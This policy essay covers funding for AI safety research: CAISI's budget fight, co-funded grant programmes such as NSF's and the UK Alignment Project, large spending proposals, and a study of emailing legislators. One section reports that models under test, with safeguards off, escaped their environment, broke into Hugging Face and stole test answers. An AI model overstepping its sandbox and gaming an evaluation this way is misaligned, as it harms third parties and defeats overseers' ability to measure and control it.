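Obernolte had first tried to raise CAISI's funding as part of a much larger bill. On 4 June he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. It would also bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. Most Democrats found that provision too broad. Although the dispute had nothing to do with CAISI's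 budget, it all but ended the draft's chances in that Congress.

The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. Obernolte introduced the one for CAISI, H.R. 9363, on 18 June with sponsors from both parties. It would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice what CAISI gets from Congress but a fifth of the figure in the draft.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) contains the version that the committee considered. Its main provisions on CAISI's powers and staff are modest:

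- Companies would decide whether to let the centre test their models, and it could not make or enforce rules.
- The director could publish test results, but would need a company's consent to release information the company had supplied.
- The centre could hire up to 15 experts outside the normal civil service pay rules, for no more than the vice president's salary.
- The Commerce Department could study how much money the centre needs, but would not have to.
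- The centre's legal basis would expire after five years.

The committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June. Its chairman, Texas Republican Brian Babin, said he wanted more than $20 million but did not want to endanger the bill's progress. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) quotes Obernolte as saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI would need. He also withdrew an amendment to remove the limit of 15 experts. The senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have voted for the $100 million.

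The committee approved $20 million even though the chairman, the senior Democrat and the bill's author all wanted more. The members did not spell out why, but two people familiar with the discussions told Transformer that House rules limited the bill to the Appropriations Committee's ceiling of $20 million. They said the rule stopped the amendments before anyone formally introduced them, which does not quite match Roll Call's account. But a ceiling would explain why Babin thought a larger figure could endanger the bill.

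H.R. 9363 would establish CAISI in law, making it harder for a president to abolish. But the $20 million would also act as a ceiling on appropriations, so supporters who wanted $100 million would first have to amend the law.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Four weeks after the vote, CAISI's supporters got the kind of incident that often changes budgets. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to test how well the models could exploit software flaws. The models got out of the test environment and onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, then broke in and took them. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it.

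OpenAI called the attack "unprecedented" and cited tests by AISI in London to show how capable its models had become. CAISI could not have provided such public evidence, because six weeks earlier the White House had stopped it from publishing.

Kratsios was due to appear before the House Science Committee the next day. At the hearing, Obernolte cited the attack as proof that CAISI's work was urgent, and asked whether it had enough resources. Kratsios answered that it could "certainly benefit from more", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He said the government struggled to recruit testers because they could earn much more in industry, and that it needed to attract talented people for short "tours of duty". Obernolte said CAISI would eventually need about $100 million a year.

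This was the clearest support anyone in the Trump White House had given to a larger CAISI, and it went beyond Kratsios's emphasis on standards in January. But Kratsios named no sum, and the administration had already asked Congress to cut NIST's budget by more than half for 2027. At the same hearing, Kratsios said that federal research funding as a whole would fall that year. The government did have $5 billion to promote the use of AI in scientific research (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*), which is 50 times what Obernolte wanted for CAISI.

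The first new bill prompted by the attack would let the government shut down or restrict dangerous AI models. Members of the House presented this "kill switch" bill on 23 July, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. A government would need good tests to use such a power sensibly, so the bill could have strengthened the case for CAISI. But a legislator who wants to respond to a frightening event can introduce a shutdown bill within two days, and it attracts more attention than more money for a testing centre.

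The attack also came at a poor time in the budget year. Congress had set 2026 funding in January, and the House Appropriations Committee had recommended 2027 funding in May. H.R. 9363 had already left committee with the smaller figure in it. By 17 September none of the AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor, though Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The British Treasury could announce its own AI security package without waiting for a committee.

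### Why broad support did not become money

Tight budgets are part of the explanation. CAISI shares an appropriations bill with the FBI, NASA and the census, so any increase has to come out of the same total. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes balancing these priorities with "limited resources". But the $100 million that Obernolte wanted is only about 0.12% of the $81 billion in the Senate's version of the bill.

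In fiscal year 2026, Congress raised NIST's budget by $392 million, 39 times CAISI's allowance, but kept CAISI's limit at $10 million. Some of the increase may have paid for projects that members had requested for their own states and districts, a kind of spending Congress had left out of the previous year's bill. Members can point voters to money they obtained for a local laboratory, but few voters have heard of CAISI. A shortage of money explains why CAISI had to compete for funds, but not why it got no increase when NIST's budget grew so much.

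Congress had also never authorized CAISI, so appropriators had no statutory list of duties to help them judge whether $10 million was enough. They treated CAISI as one item within NIST's AI work. The lack of authorization and the lack of money reinforced each other. If Transformer's sources are right, the appropriators' ceiling held down the sum in H.R. 9363, and that small sum gave them little reason to provide more.

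A detailed estimate of what CAISI needed might have helped, since Obernolte raised that question in committee and had no answer. CAISI's staff were best placed to write one, but they could not send Congress their own budget request. Outside groups could have written one instead. The four senators who requested $10 million in January 2024 had an itemised plan, and theirs was the only request that Congress met in full.

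Most of CAISI's champions had little direct control over appropriations. Obernolte, Babin and Lofgren spoke for the committee that writes science policy, and Kratsios advises the president on science but does not draw up the budget. The coalition did write to the leaders of the appropriations committees and subcommittees, but none of them publicly made CAISI a personal cause. One appropriator willing to give up something else for CAISI might have helped more than dozens of additional signatures.

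OpenAI's *Building A Stronger AI Safety Authority*, published in June 2026, called for permanent funding and easier hiring for CAISI. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* reported that Altman spent a week in Washington urging Congress to spend more on testing AI but not to require approval before a model's release. OpenAI had a commercial reason to want a well-funded centre that tests models by agreement, because such a centre would be a good argument against compulsory approval.

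Signing a letter takes a company almost no effort, yet fewer companies did so over time. Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in April 2024. Anthropic was the only leading AI developer to sign in May 2025, and none signed in April 2026. Some may not have wanted to support funding that a new president had not requested. How hard they lobbied in private is unknown, but companies with so much influence in Washington could probably have won a few tens of millions of dollars if they had made it a main demand.

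White House control is probably the most important reason why the support of 2026 did not lead to more funding. It does not explain the earlier years, when the first obstacle was Congress's failure to pass its spending bills. But in 2026 an appropriator defending an increase would have had to explain why a centre with no permanent head needed more money while the White House was giving part of the testing to other agencies. The ban on publishing also weakened the case for an increase, because CAISI could no longer show what it had achieved. When OpenAI and Anthropic released the models that had caused so much argument that summer, their safety documents listed several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by CAISI. Public evidence of this kind had helped AISI's case with ministers.

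The emphasis on national security may have made this worse. It helped CAISI survive in 2025, but it also gave security officials a reason to claim the work once models could break into real computer systems. In October 2026 the White House was planning to bring in three of CAISI's senior officials, who would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Some people told the Associated Press that the move could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Much of any new money is likely to pay for classified tests.

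## Funds shared by governments, foundations and companies

The coalition that wrote to Congress about CAISI offered political support but no money. A foundation or company can also offer to pay part of the cost of research, which is called co-funding. This makes an official's decision easier. An official who wants a $20 million research programme and has a partner with $5 million needs to find only $15 million. The partner may know the field better than the agency and can help it decide which problems to study. Its willingness to pay also shows that somebody outside government wants the research, and a rush of applicants can show the same once the fund opens.

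The partner also takes a risk, because the government might have paid the full cost without help, or might stop paying when the partner does.

### Open Philanthropy's $5 million

In February 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF) invited American universities and non-profit research organisations to apply for $20 million of grants, half in fiscal year 2023 and half in 2024. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, gave $5 million, leaving NSF to provide the other $15 million. According to *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a post on a website for alignment researchers, the offer followed a year of negotiation, and Open Philanthropy's support was "essential to creating this opportunity". That claim is plausible, but it comes from a note thanking the donor, so an NSF official's account would be better evidence.

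NSF's 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, offered grants of up to $800,000 over three years or up to $1.5 million over four. Applicants had to state exactly what safety meant for their system, then show by experiment or mathematical proof that the system met that standard. NSF excluded projects that would make AI safer mainly by making it better at standard tasks, so it at least tried to avoid funding more powerful AI. It also excluded research on protecting systems from attackers, which ruled out much of the work on misuse.

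Outside experts reviewed the proposals, and NSF decided which ones to fund. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, could watch the process and read the reviews without the reviewers' names, but they had no vote. Their employees could not take part in any proposal, even by writing a letter of support.

NSF announced that the first grants totaled $10.9 million for 11 projects. A University of Virginia team aimed to find faults in self-driving software by simulating rare but realistic situations. Researchers at Virginia Tech and Berkeley worked on power systems, and a Princeton group worked on a monitor that can step in when a robot is about to act unsafely. Only two projects, one at Harvard and one shared by UCLA and the University of Illinois, were clearly about generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT.

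The return was mixed for Open Philanthropy, which made the grant as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. Two projects of average size cost about $2 million, while a quarter of the first round was about $2.7 million. A donor who cared only about generative AI could have paid for both projects directly for less. However, some of the other methods, such as the University of Wisconsin's work on detecting data unlike anything in a system's training data, may carry over to chatbots. An NSF grant also helps a professor's career in a way that one from a little-known foundation may not, which matters in a field trying to attract academics.

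The second and last deadline was in January 2024. NSF has archived the programme, and there is no sign that it continued the work with its own money alone. Its closest successor is a forum that NSF planned in 2026 with CAISI and DARPA, the US military's research agency. Granted AI, a website for grant applicants, reported that the forum would launch that summer and award $750,000 to $3 million to projects lasting up to a year. The White House had called for government funding of alignment research in July 2025, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted, so the administration probably did more to prompt the forum than a foundation's grant two years earlier.

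### The Alignment Project

In Britain the government set up the fund and then looked for partners. The AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million. Canada's AI Safety Institute, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences had already joined, along with the British public funders UKRI and ARIA. In the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, ministers invited others to join. Researchers anywhere could apply for £50,000 to £1 million, and Amazon offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits.

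The £15 million fund (about $20 million) was large for alignment research at the time. Open Philanthropy had given about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, by Transformer's count.

By 20 February 2026 the fund's total had passed £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, almost half of the increase, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute and several private funders had also joined. On the same day the UK's AISI announced grants averaging about £450,000 to 60 projects in eight countries.

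Many of the winners came from outside computer science. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a team led by the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who are studying incentives for AI systems. One of their questions is whether developers could influence a system's behaviour by choosing what it remembers and forgets. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. If it works, developers may be able to steer a model towards safer behaviour. The Stanford team will also examine whether a related change speeds up training and improves performance, which AI companies would want for commercial reasons.

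#### More than 740 rejections

AISI received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13.

Most of those rejections are poor evidence of how much good research lacks money. The AI Security Institute's *How to apply* allowed one week to sort the initial applications, and many may have been weak or off the subject. The 41 proposals that were shortlisted and then rejected are more useful to a campaigner, because the institute had assigned an expert to each shortlisted applicant for four weeks to improve the proposal. At the average grant, funding all 41 would have cost about £18 million. Some presumably did not deserve funding, but a costed list of reviewed projects is better to show the Treasury than a general complaint that the field is short of money.

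#### How much of the money is public

The government has published the total but not the taxpayers' share. In a written answer to Parliament titled *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) described "a funding consortium distributing up to £27m" without giving a breakdown.

Because of OpenAI's grant, public money made up at most 79% of the £27 million, or at most 61% if the total also includes all the Amazon credits. The real share must be lower, since Microsoft, Anthropic and the private foundations also contributed, but nobody outside the coalition can tell by how much.

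Canada's C$1 million is roughly 2% of the fund, and CIFAR gives it to four projects at Canadian universities. One project, led by Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta, aims to estimate failure rates so low that ordinary testing would never catch a failure. Another, led by Zhijing Jin at the University of Toronto, uses game theory to look for guarantees about groups of AI agents that work together. Brooks reports that the Canadian teams also get computing and expert support, so Canada spent its money at home and still gained from belonging to a larger programme. But Canada had announced its institute's budget before the Alignment Project existed, so the C$1 million was probably a new use for money already approved.

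The amount Australia gave is not public. Australia's AI Safety Institute exists to test models, support regulators and influence international rules. Joining a shared fund let it support alignment research without building its own grant programme.

The partners' money may also have mattered because a foundation or company can more easily pay for a two-year project, which suits a university that has to hire a researcher first. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the AI Security Institute (AISI) recommended that projects it funded directly last four to six months, compared with 6 to 24 months for the fund as a whole. AISI did not explain the difference, but it may reflect the British financial year, which ends in March, because AISI planned to choose the winners in November. One applicant objected that two weeks between the decision and the start of work left no time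 to recruit anyone.

#### The missing second round

In February both the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the government promised that a second round would open in the summer. By August AISI had changed its plans. AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as "unlikely", though AISI expected to offer other academic grants.

AISI gave no reason. It may have been short of staff, because its alignment researchers advise the projects as well as doing their own work. It had also lost Geoffrey Irving to Resolution, the new alignment research organisation. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution is more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project, so some researchers who would have applied to AISI may now look to Resolution instead. A shortage of money might explain the decision in August but not a further delay, because the Treasury promised AISI £120 million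 in October. That could pay for four rounds of £27 million without any partners, if AISI chose to spend it that way.

### Did private money bring in public money?

| | NSF programme | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $20 million | Over £27 million |
| Known private money | $5 million (25%) | £5.6 million from OpenAI (21%), plus undisclosed sums |
| Who chose the projects | NSF | An expert panel, though each funder could score applications by its own criteria |
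| What happened next | NSF archived the programme after the 2024 deadline | AISI promised a second round for summer 2026, then dropped it for that year |

Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million and NSF $15 million, so each dollar from Open Philanthropy nominally brought in three from NSF. The true ratio depends on what NSF would have funded without the offer. Congress sets NSF's budget, so the $15 million probably came out of other research. It still counts as new money for AI safety if it would otherwise have gone to unrelated work, such as faster databases. But NSF might have supported some of the work on robots and power systems anyway. If it would have spent $10 million on similar projects, Open Philanthropy's $5 million added only $5 million of public money, or one dollar for each of its own.

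The Alignment Project is weaker evidence that private funding leads governments to contribute, because the government did so much of the persuading. OpenAI and Microsoft joined after AISI had designed the fund and called for proposals, so they cannot have prompted it. Anthropic, Amazon and the foundations that joined at the start may have encouraged AISI to go ahead or to be more ambitious, but AISI already employed an alignment team and had its own reasons to want more research.

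OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains that its grant let the fund pay for more approved projects in the first round, so the money did not simply replace the government's. The risk of replacement is greater over several years. This is the reverse of the usual worry, which is that public money will crowd out private money. A minister who can announce £27 million while paying only part of it has less reason to ask the Treasury for more. Because the government's share is undisclosed, the published figures would not show whether it had fallen.

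A foundation could reduce this danger by tying its offer to a rising public contribution. It might pay half of a programme's cost in the first year, a quarter in the second and nothing from the third, provided the agency published its own spending each year. An American agency could not guarantee its share, since Congress sets its budget a year at a time. But the agreement would give the programme's supporters a specific sum to request, which the CAISI coalition lacked in 2026.

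### Company money and independence

OpenAI and Anthropic help pay for a fund run by AISI, which tests their models. OpenAI's £5.6 million contribution equals about a twelfth of AISI's budget for 2025/26, although it goes to outside researchers and not to AISI's testers. It would be awkward for AISI to criticise a donor just before asking for another contribution, even if nobody at the company mentioned the money.

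OpenAI says that its grant did not influence the selection process. The timing supports this, because experts had already reviewed the proposals when OpenAI announced its support. So does the involvement of Renaissance Philanthropy, a separate organisation that helps to administer the money. If a company joined before a second round opened, the timing would not support such a claim.

AISI's rules are looser than NSF's. A panel assesses the final applications independently of the "research sponsors", but that term refers to the experts who helped applicants improve their proposals, not to the funders. Each funder can score applications by its own criteria and attach its own conditions to a grant. This makes it easier to recruit funders such as Canada, which prefers Canadian projects. It may also let a company favour research that suits it, which NSF's rules did not allow Open Philanthropy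 to do.

Some of the fund's advisers also have ties to AI companies or grant winners. Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) lists Sydney Levine as a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind. Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit whose proposal for an AI system designed to be safe from the outset won one of the 60 grants. The advisers guide the fund's direction, while expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals, so Bengio may have had no part in LawZero's selection. In a small field, most people qualified to advise a fund will know some of its applicants. AISI could still help outsiders judge the result by publishing which advisers and funders, if any, scored each winning project.

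Critics have questioned the companies' role since the launch. City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* warned that relying heavily on corporate partners raised doubts about independence, and reported that some unnamed researchers doubted a voluntary coalition could keep pace with AI. In Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026), Mark Boost welcomed the research but warned against depending on foreign technology companies. Boost runs Civo, a British cloud provider that competes with Amazon and Microsoft, and his main concern was who stores Britain's data, which is a separate question from who chooses the research.

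Company money may influence which questions researchers study more than who wins a particular grant. OpenAI argues that AI companies are best placed to do research that needs advanced models and a lot of computing, while outsiders can explore theory and unconventional ideas. That division is sensible given the cost of experiments on the largest models, but it would leave the companies to investigate their own most powerful products, where the public has most reason to want independent research.

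## Large spending targets that governments did not adopt

The NSF programme and the Alignment Project each cost less than $40 million and had an agency ready to run it. In the same years, prominent scientists, four senators and several think tanks proposed far larger spending targets that no government adopted: a third of all AI research budgets, $32 billion a year for AI research, and a laboratory costing tens of billions of euros.

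### A third of AI research budgets

In October 2023, days before the Bletchley Park summit, 25 researchers posted a short paper that *Science* published the following May. They included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. The paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), called on large technology companies and public funders to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on safety and ethical use. The money would cover oversight, interpretability, tests for dangerous abilities and defences against misuse, but also work on reducing bias.

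Their main evidence of neglect was an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications concern safety. They argued that making models bigger would not by itself solve these problems, and that more research might make progress because so little had been done. They also admitted that nobody knew whether technical work could succeed in time. These points support spending much more, but they don't justify choosing a third over a fifth or a half. On the size of the share, they said only that a third would be comparable to what funders spend on making AI more capable, which is true only if another third or so goes to something else, such as applying AI in medicine.

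The US government publishes enough detail to show what a third would mean. The table uses estimates for fiscal year 2025 from the *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) by NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal research on computing.

| Funder | AI research, 2025 | One third |
|---|---|---|
| All agencies outside the Pentagon | $3,337 million | $1,112 million |
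| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | $1,265 million | $422 million |
| NSF | $890 million | $297 million |
| Energy Department, without its nuclear weapons agency | $560 million | $187 million |
| NIST | $56 million | $19 million |

The $1.1 billion total is more than eight times what all governments with known budgets together spend on AI safety in a year. At the Alignment Project's average grant, it would pay for about 1,900 projects a year, while the Alignment Project shortlisted 101.

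Applying a one-third target to every agency would also divide the spending oddly. NIH has the largest AI budget outside the Pentagon, but it studies disease, and about 40% of that budget is for managing and analysing large datasets. If NIH were exempt, the other agencies would have to spend 54% of their AI budgets on safety to reach the same total. NIST would have to spend only $19 million, slightly less than the House Science Committee voted to authorize for CAISI alone.

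Nobody outside government can tell how far safety research's share of the present budget is from a third. NITRD's "security and resilience" heading includes research on interpretability and on keeping AI systems controllable, but NITRD gives no sum for that heading, which would make it easy to relabel other research as safety research.

The idea of a fixed share has had more success in debates about companies. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superhuman AI. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, the month Science published the paper. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* cites both the OpenAI pledge and the one-third call as forerunners of newer proposals for minimum shares of computing. In its reference case, a company gives 5% of its computing to safety research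 and 50% to making models more capable. A third of that combined 55% would be about 18% of the company's total.

### The Senate's $32 billion

On 15 May 2024, five days before the Science paper came out, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group released a plan for AI policy, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. The group consisted of the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, and the Democrat Martin Heinrich. They had spent the previous year organising three briefings for senators and nine forums with more than 150 experts. The plan urged the administration and the Senate Appropriations Committee to reach "at least $32 billion per year for (non-defense) AI innovation" as soon as possible.

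They took the figure from a national commission on AI. According to AIP's *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes ‘Emergency’ R&D Surge*, the commission estimated in 2021 that agencies had spent about $1 billion in fiscal year 2020, and proposed doubling that amount every year for five years. This gives $32 billion, so the figure came from a growth rate, not from the costs of particular projects.

The senators mostly defended the spending on economic grounds. Rounds said the money would "pay dividends to the taxpayers" and pointed to China's spending, according to Insurance Journal's *US Senators Unveil AI Policy Roadmap, Seek Government Funding Boost* (2024). Because Congress had capped ordinary spending for two years, Schumer wanted emergency appropriations, which do not count against such caps. He had used a similar route in 2022 for the CHIPS and Science Act, which funded semiconductor factories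 and research.

The senators set no amount for safety, so Congress could have followed their wording and spent nearly all of the $32 billion a year on robotics, biotechnology and chip design. Their list of priorities included the US AI Safety Institute, in the same item as NIST's backlog of building repairs. It also included research on "trustworthy AI" and, in a separate defence section, tools for evaluating models and work on chemical, biological and nuclear threats. If Congress had applied the one-third rule, safety would have received $10.7 billion a year.

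The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, mainly called for licensing and liability rules in *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024). It also proposed that any money for coordinating work on AI and critical infrastructure come with a requirement to fund safety and security research, a condition that would have cost Congress nothing extra.

Congress did not pass the emergency funding. Republicans won the Senate that November, and Schumer stopped being majority leader. A stopgap spending measure then held research funding for 2025 at the previous year's level, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*. By NITRD's figures, spending on AI research outside the Pentagon still rose from $3.1 billion in 2024 to $3.3 billion in 2025, presumably because agencies shifted money within their budgets. The increase of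 about $230 million closed less than 1% of the gap between spending and the target.

For 2026, President Trump requested about $2.2 billion for the same research, 34% less than in 2025. Congress gave the main research agencies more than he wanted. NSF, for example, received $8.75 billion instead of the $3.9 billion he requested, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. That sum covers every science NSF supports, and it is about a quarter of the $32 billion that the senators wanted for AI alone.

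Three of the four senators had also signed the January 2024 letter asking for $10 million for the AI Safety Institute. That small, itemised request succeeded, but the large one they made four months later did not.

### A CERN or a Manhattan Project for safety

Proposals for a big public laboratory are usually named after CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva jointly funded by European governments, or the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023) suggested a "San Francisco Project" to gather the best researchers and solve the technical problem of safe AI before anyone built human-level systems.

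The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* gave a more specific reason for public money. Companies train the models they expect to sell, so they leave other kinds unexplored. With several billion dollars, the government could train very large models before they made commercial sense and learn years in advance what such models could do. The paper compared the original Manhattan Project, which cost $24 billion in today's money, with GPT-4, which cost at most $200 million to train.

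An obvious weakness of this plan is that the government would learn about dangerous models by building them. Others could also easily reuse the name for a different goal. In November 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. Lawfare criticised the comparison as too narrow and preferred the Apollo Moon programme, but it was also discussing how to win a technological race.

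Two think tanks estimated what a public institution might cost. The International Center for Future Generations, in Brussels, proposed a European CERN for AI, and *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) developed the proposal into a plan. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from the Federation of American Scientists in Washington, proposed an enlarged CAISI, called CAISI+.

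| | CERN for AI | CAISI+ |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | €30–35 billion over three years | $155–275 million to set up, then $67–155 million a year |
| Host | A new European institution | The US Commerce Department |
| Governance | A structure that balances quick decisions with democratic oversight | Part of a government department, with emergency advice going directly to the president and National Security Council |
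| Main task | Develop trustworthy general-purpose AI by several methods at once | Test models for catastrophic risks and research their reliability and security |

CAISI+ would cost between $356 million and $740 million over three years. The European laboratory would cost roughly 40 to 100 times as much, even counting a euro as a dollar, because the International Center for Future Generations based its budget on the computing power needed to compete with leading companies, whereas CAISI+ would mostly test models that others had built. The choice between them depends on whether researchers can make AI safe by studying companies' models or must build their own. AISI's record suggests that access to companies' models is enough for a great deal of testing, but it is weaker evidence on whether a quite different design would be safer.

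Congress could fund CAISI+ without founding a new institution, because it already has a host in the Commerce Department. But there it would be as exposed to the White House as CAISI was in 2026. A European laboratory with many member states would be harder for one leader to silence, though those states would first have to agree on who pays and who decides.

The European version came closest to official support. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called for a CERN for AI, and the Commission then announced a smaller initiative called RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. The Centre for Future Generations thought a well-designed RAISE could become the research hub of its larger plan, but Science Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* said the Commission's efforts fell far short of the pan-European research centre that was needed. RAISE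 is meant to help scientists use AI, so the Commission adopted the idea of a shared institution but did not make safety its main purpose.

Even sympathisers disagreed about what such a laboratory should be for. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage favoured a joint project to develop advanced AI securely and in the global interest, but was not sure it was the right overall plan.

### Why smaller requests did better

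The call for a one-third share was addressed to every company and public funder at once, so no particular official had to respond. No official was responsible for a new laboratory either, because someone would first have to create it. The Senate plan instead spread responsibility across many agencies, under several committees. Its sponsors had formed their group because no single committee was responsible for AI. The Future of Life Institute warned at the time that leaving the details to committees could delay action until it was too late.

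The Genesis Mission is the White House's programme of more than $5 billion for using AI in research. The Energy Department leads the work, which covers 278 projects (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). The money comes from the existing budgets of NSF, NASA and other agencies, Scientific American reported. A government can evidently find billions for AI when one department is in charge and Congress does not have to provide new money. But most of this research uses AI as a tool, and other science may have to shrink to pay for it.

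The lack of a budget line matters most for the one-third call and the laboratories. Much of the $32 billion could have gone through existing accounts, including CHIPS and Science Act programmes that Congress had authorized but not fully funded. Congress's choice not to spend more on research it had already authorized was a warning sign.

None of the large targets came with a convincing account of who would do so much safety research when experienced researchers were already scarce. A laboratory could quickly spend billions on chips but would still need people to design the experiments. The senators wanted to increase spending about tenfold, which the commission's original timetable would at least have spread over several years.

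Better planning might not have been enough to get the large targets adopted. NIST's request for $47.7 million in 2025 had an agency, an account and a purpose, and it still failed. The large targets also cost far more than the successful requests, so these few cases cannot show how much of their failure was due to cost and how much to poor planning.

### Do large targets shift what seems reasonable?

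Supporters of large targets can reply that they never expected the full sum. They can argue that a demand for $32 billion makes $100 million look moderate, and that repeating the demand changes what officials regard as a normal amount. If so, smaller budgets should grow after a large target becomes well known, or officials should cite the target when they increase funding.

The $32 billion figure had far more effect on think tanks than on appropriations. SCSP (2024), a think tank on technology and national security, was still measuring federal spending against it four months after the Senate plan. CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership* used it again nearly five years after the commission proposed it, but said it might no longer be feasible. The AI Safety Institute, which the senators had named as a priority, stayed at $10 million a year. Their plan could not have helped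 it win that money, because Congress had approved it two months earlier.

CAISI offers a slightly better case. The $100 million a year that Obernolte wanted for it falls within the range for CAISI+, so the larger plan may have influenced him, but $100 million is also a round number that any legislator might choose. Despite that starting figure, the committee's bill included no more than $20 million for CAISI, less than a third of the lowest yearly cost of CAISI+. In Europe, the call for a CERN for AI may have helped bring about RAISE. This is evidence that a large proposal can lead to a smaller institution, but it doesn't show that such a proposal can produce an institution devoted to safety.

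Another argument for modest requests is that officials can accept them without first agreeing about the danger. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues look for measures that cost little or bring clear benefits even if the risks they fear from automated AI research prove unlikely. By contrast, Bengio and colleagues argue that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. Someone who accepts that will worry that a small budget lets a government appear to be acting while the risk grows.

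The value of a small budget depends largely on whether it grows. AISI's grew, but CAISI's first $10 million became its limit. Campaigners can reduce the risk of a budget staying small by asking for a rising share of research funding instead of a distant spending target. One percentage point of NSF's AI research budget is about $9 million, slightly less than the yearly cost of the safety programme that NSF let lapse after 2024.

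## Persuading legislators: briefing campaigns and a field experiment

Even a modest budget request needs a politician to take it up, and most politicians know little about AI. Campaigners have tried to interest them with emails, briefings and public statements. Researchers can test whether such efforts work by choosing at random which legislators to contact and comparing them with the rest. Without random selection, a message may seem persuasive only because it happened to reach people who already agreed with it.

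### Emails to 7,300 offices

Schiff and Schiff (2023) ran such a test on AI policy, reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*. In late 2021, they and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each office received one of six emails at random. Two contained a story, two contained expert information, and two only introduced the think tank, as a control. Within each pair, one email emphasized technological competition and the other emphasized ethics.

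One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of faulty facial recognition (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). The expert emails came with fact sheets. All six emails invited the office to a webinar that December, and the researchers counted link clicks, registrations and attendance.

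Expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with the control, and stories raised it by 34%. The gap between the two is too small to show that stories work better. Legislators engaged with ethics as much as with competition, whatever their party, so campaigners may not need to talk about China to get legislators to engage. Offices in well-resourced legislatures responded more, as did those in states with little experience of AI policy. These last two findings are only correlations, because researchers can't randomly assign resources or experience to legislatures.

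The 28% and 34% are relative increases, and few legislators respond to this kind of email. *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* reports a 2021 trial in which researchers emailed 6,509 state legislators material on mental health and addiction policy. About 19% of legislators viewed the first email, 3% clicked a link and 0.3% asked for a consultation. If 3% of offices had responded to the think tank's control email, a 34% increase would have brought the figure to about 4%, or one more office in every hundred. That is a good result for an email, but about 96% of offices would still not have responded. The health trial also found that the tested version got more views than the control but not more clicks, so a gain at one step may not carry over to the next.

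Clicking a link is also a much smaller commitment than voting for a budget. The think tank asked legislators for about an hour of their time, not for money, and state legislators do not fund CAISI or the National Science Foundation. The think tank sent the emails a year before ChatGPT's release, when AI was a minor issue in most states. A legislator's party may matter more now. In *How new issues become polarized*, Schiff observes that early American AI policymaking looked bipartisan and examines how partisanship develops, using a survey of 129 state legislators and case studies of three states.

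### The same facts from a lobbyist and from a staff member

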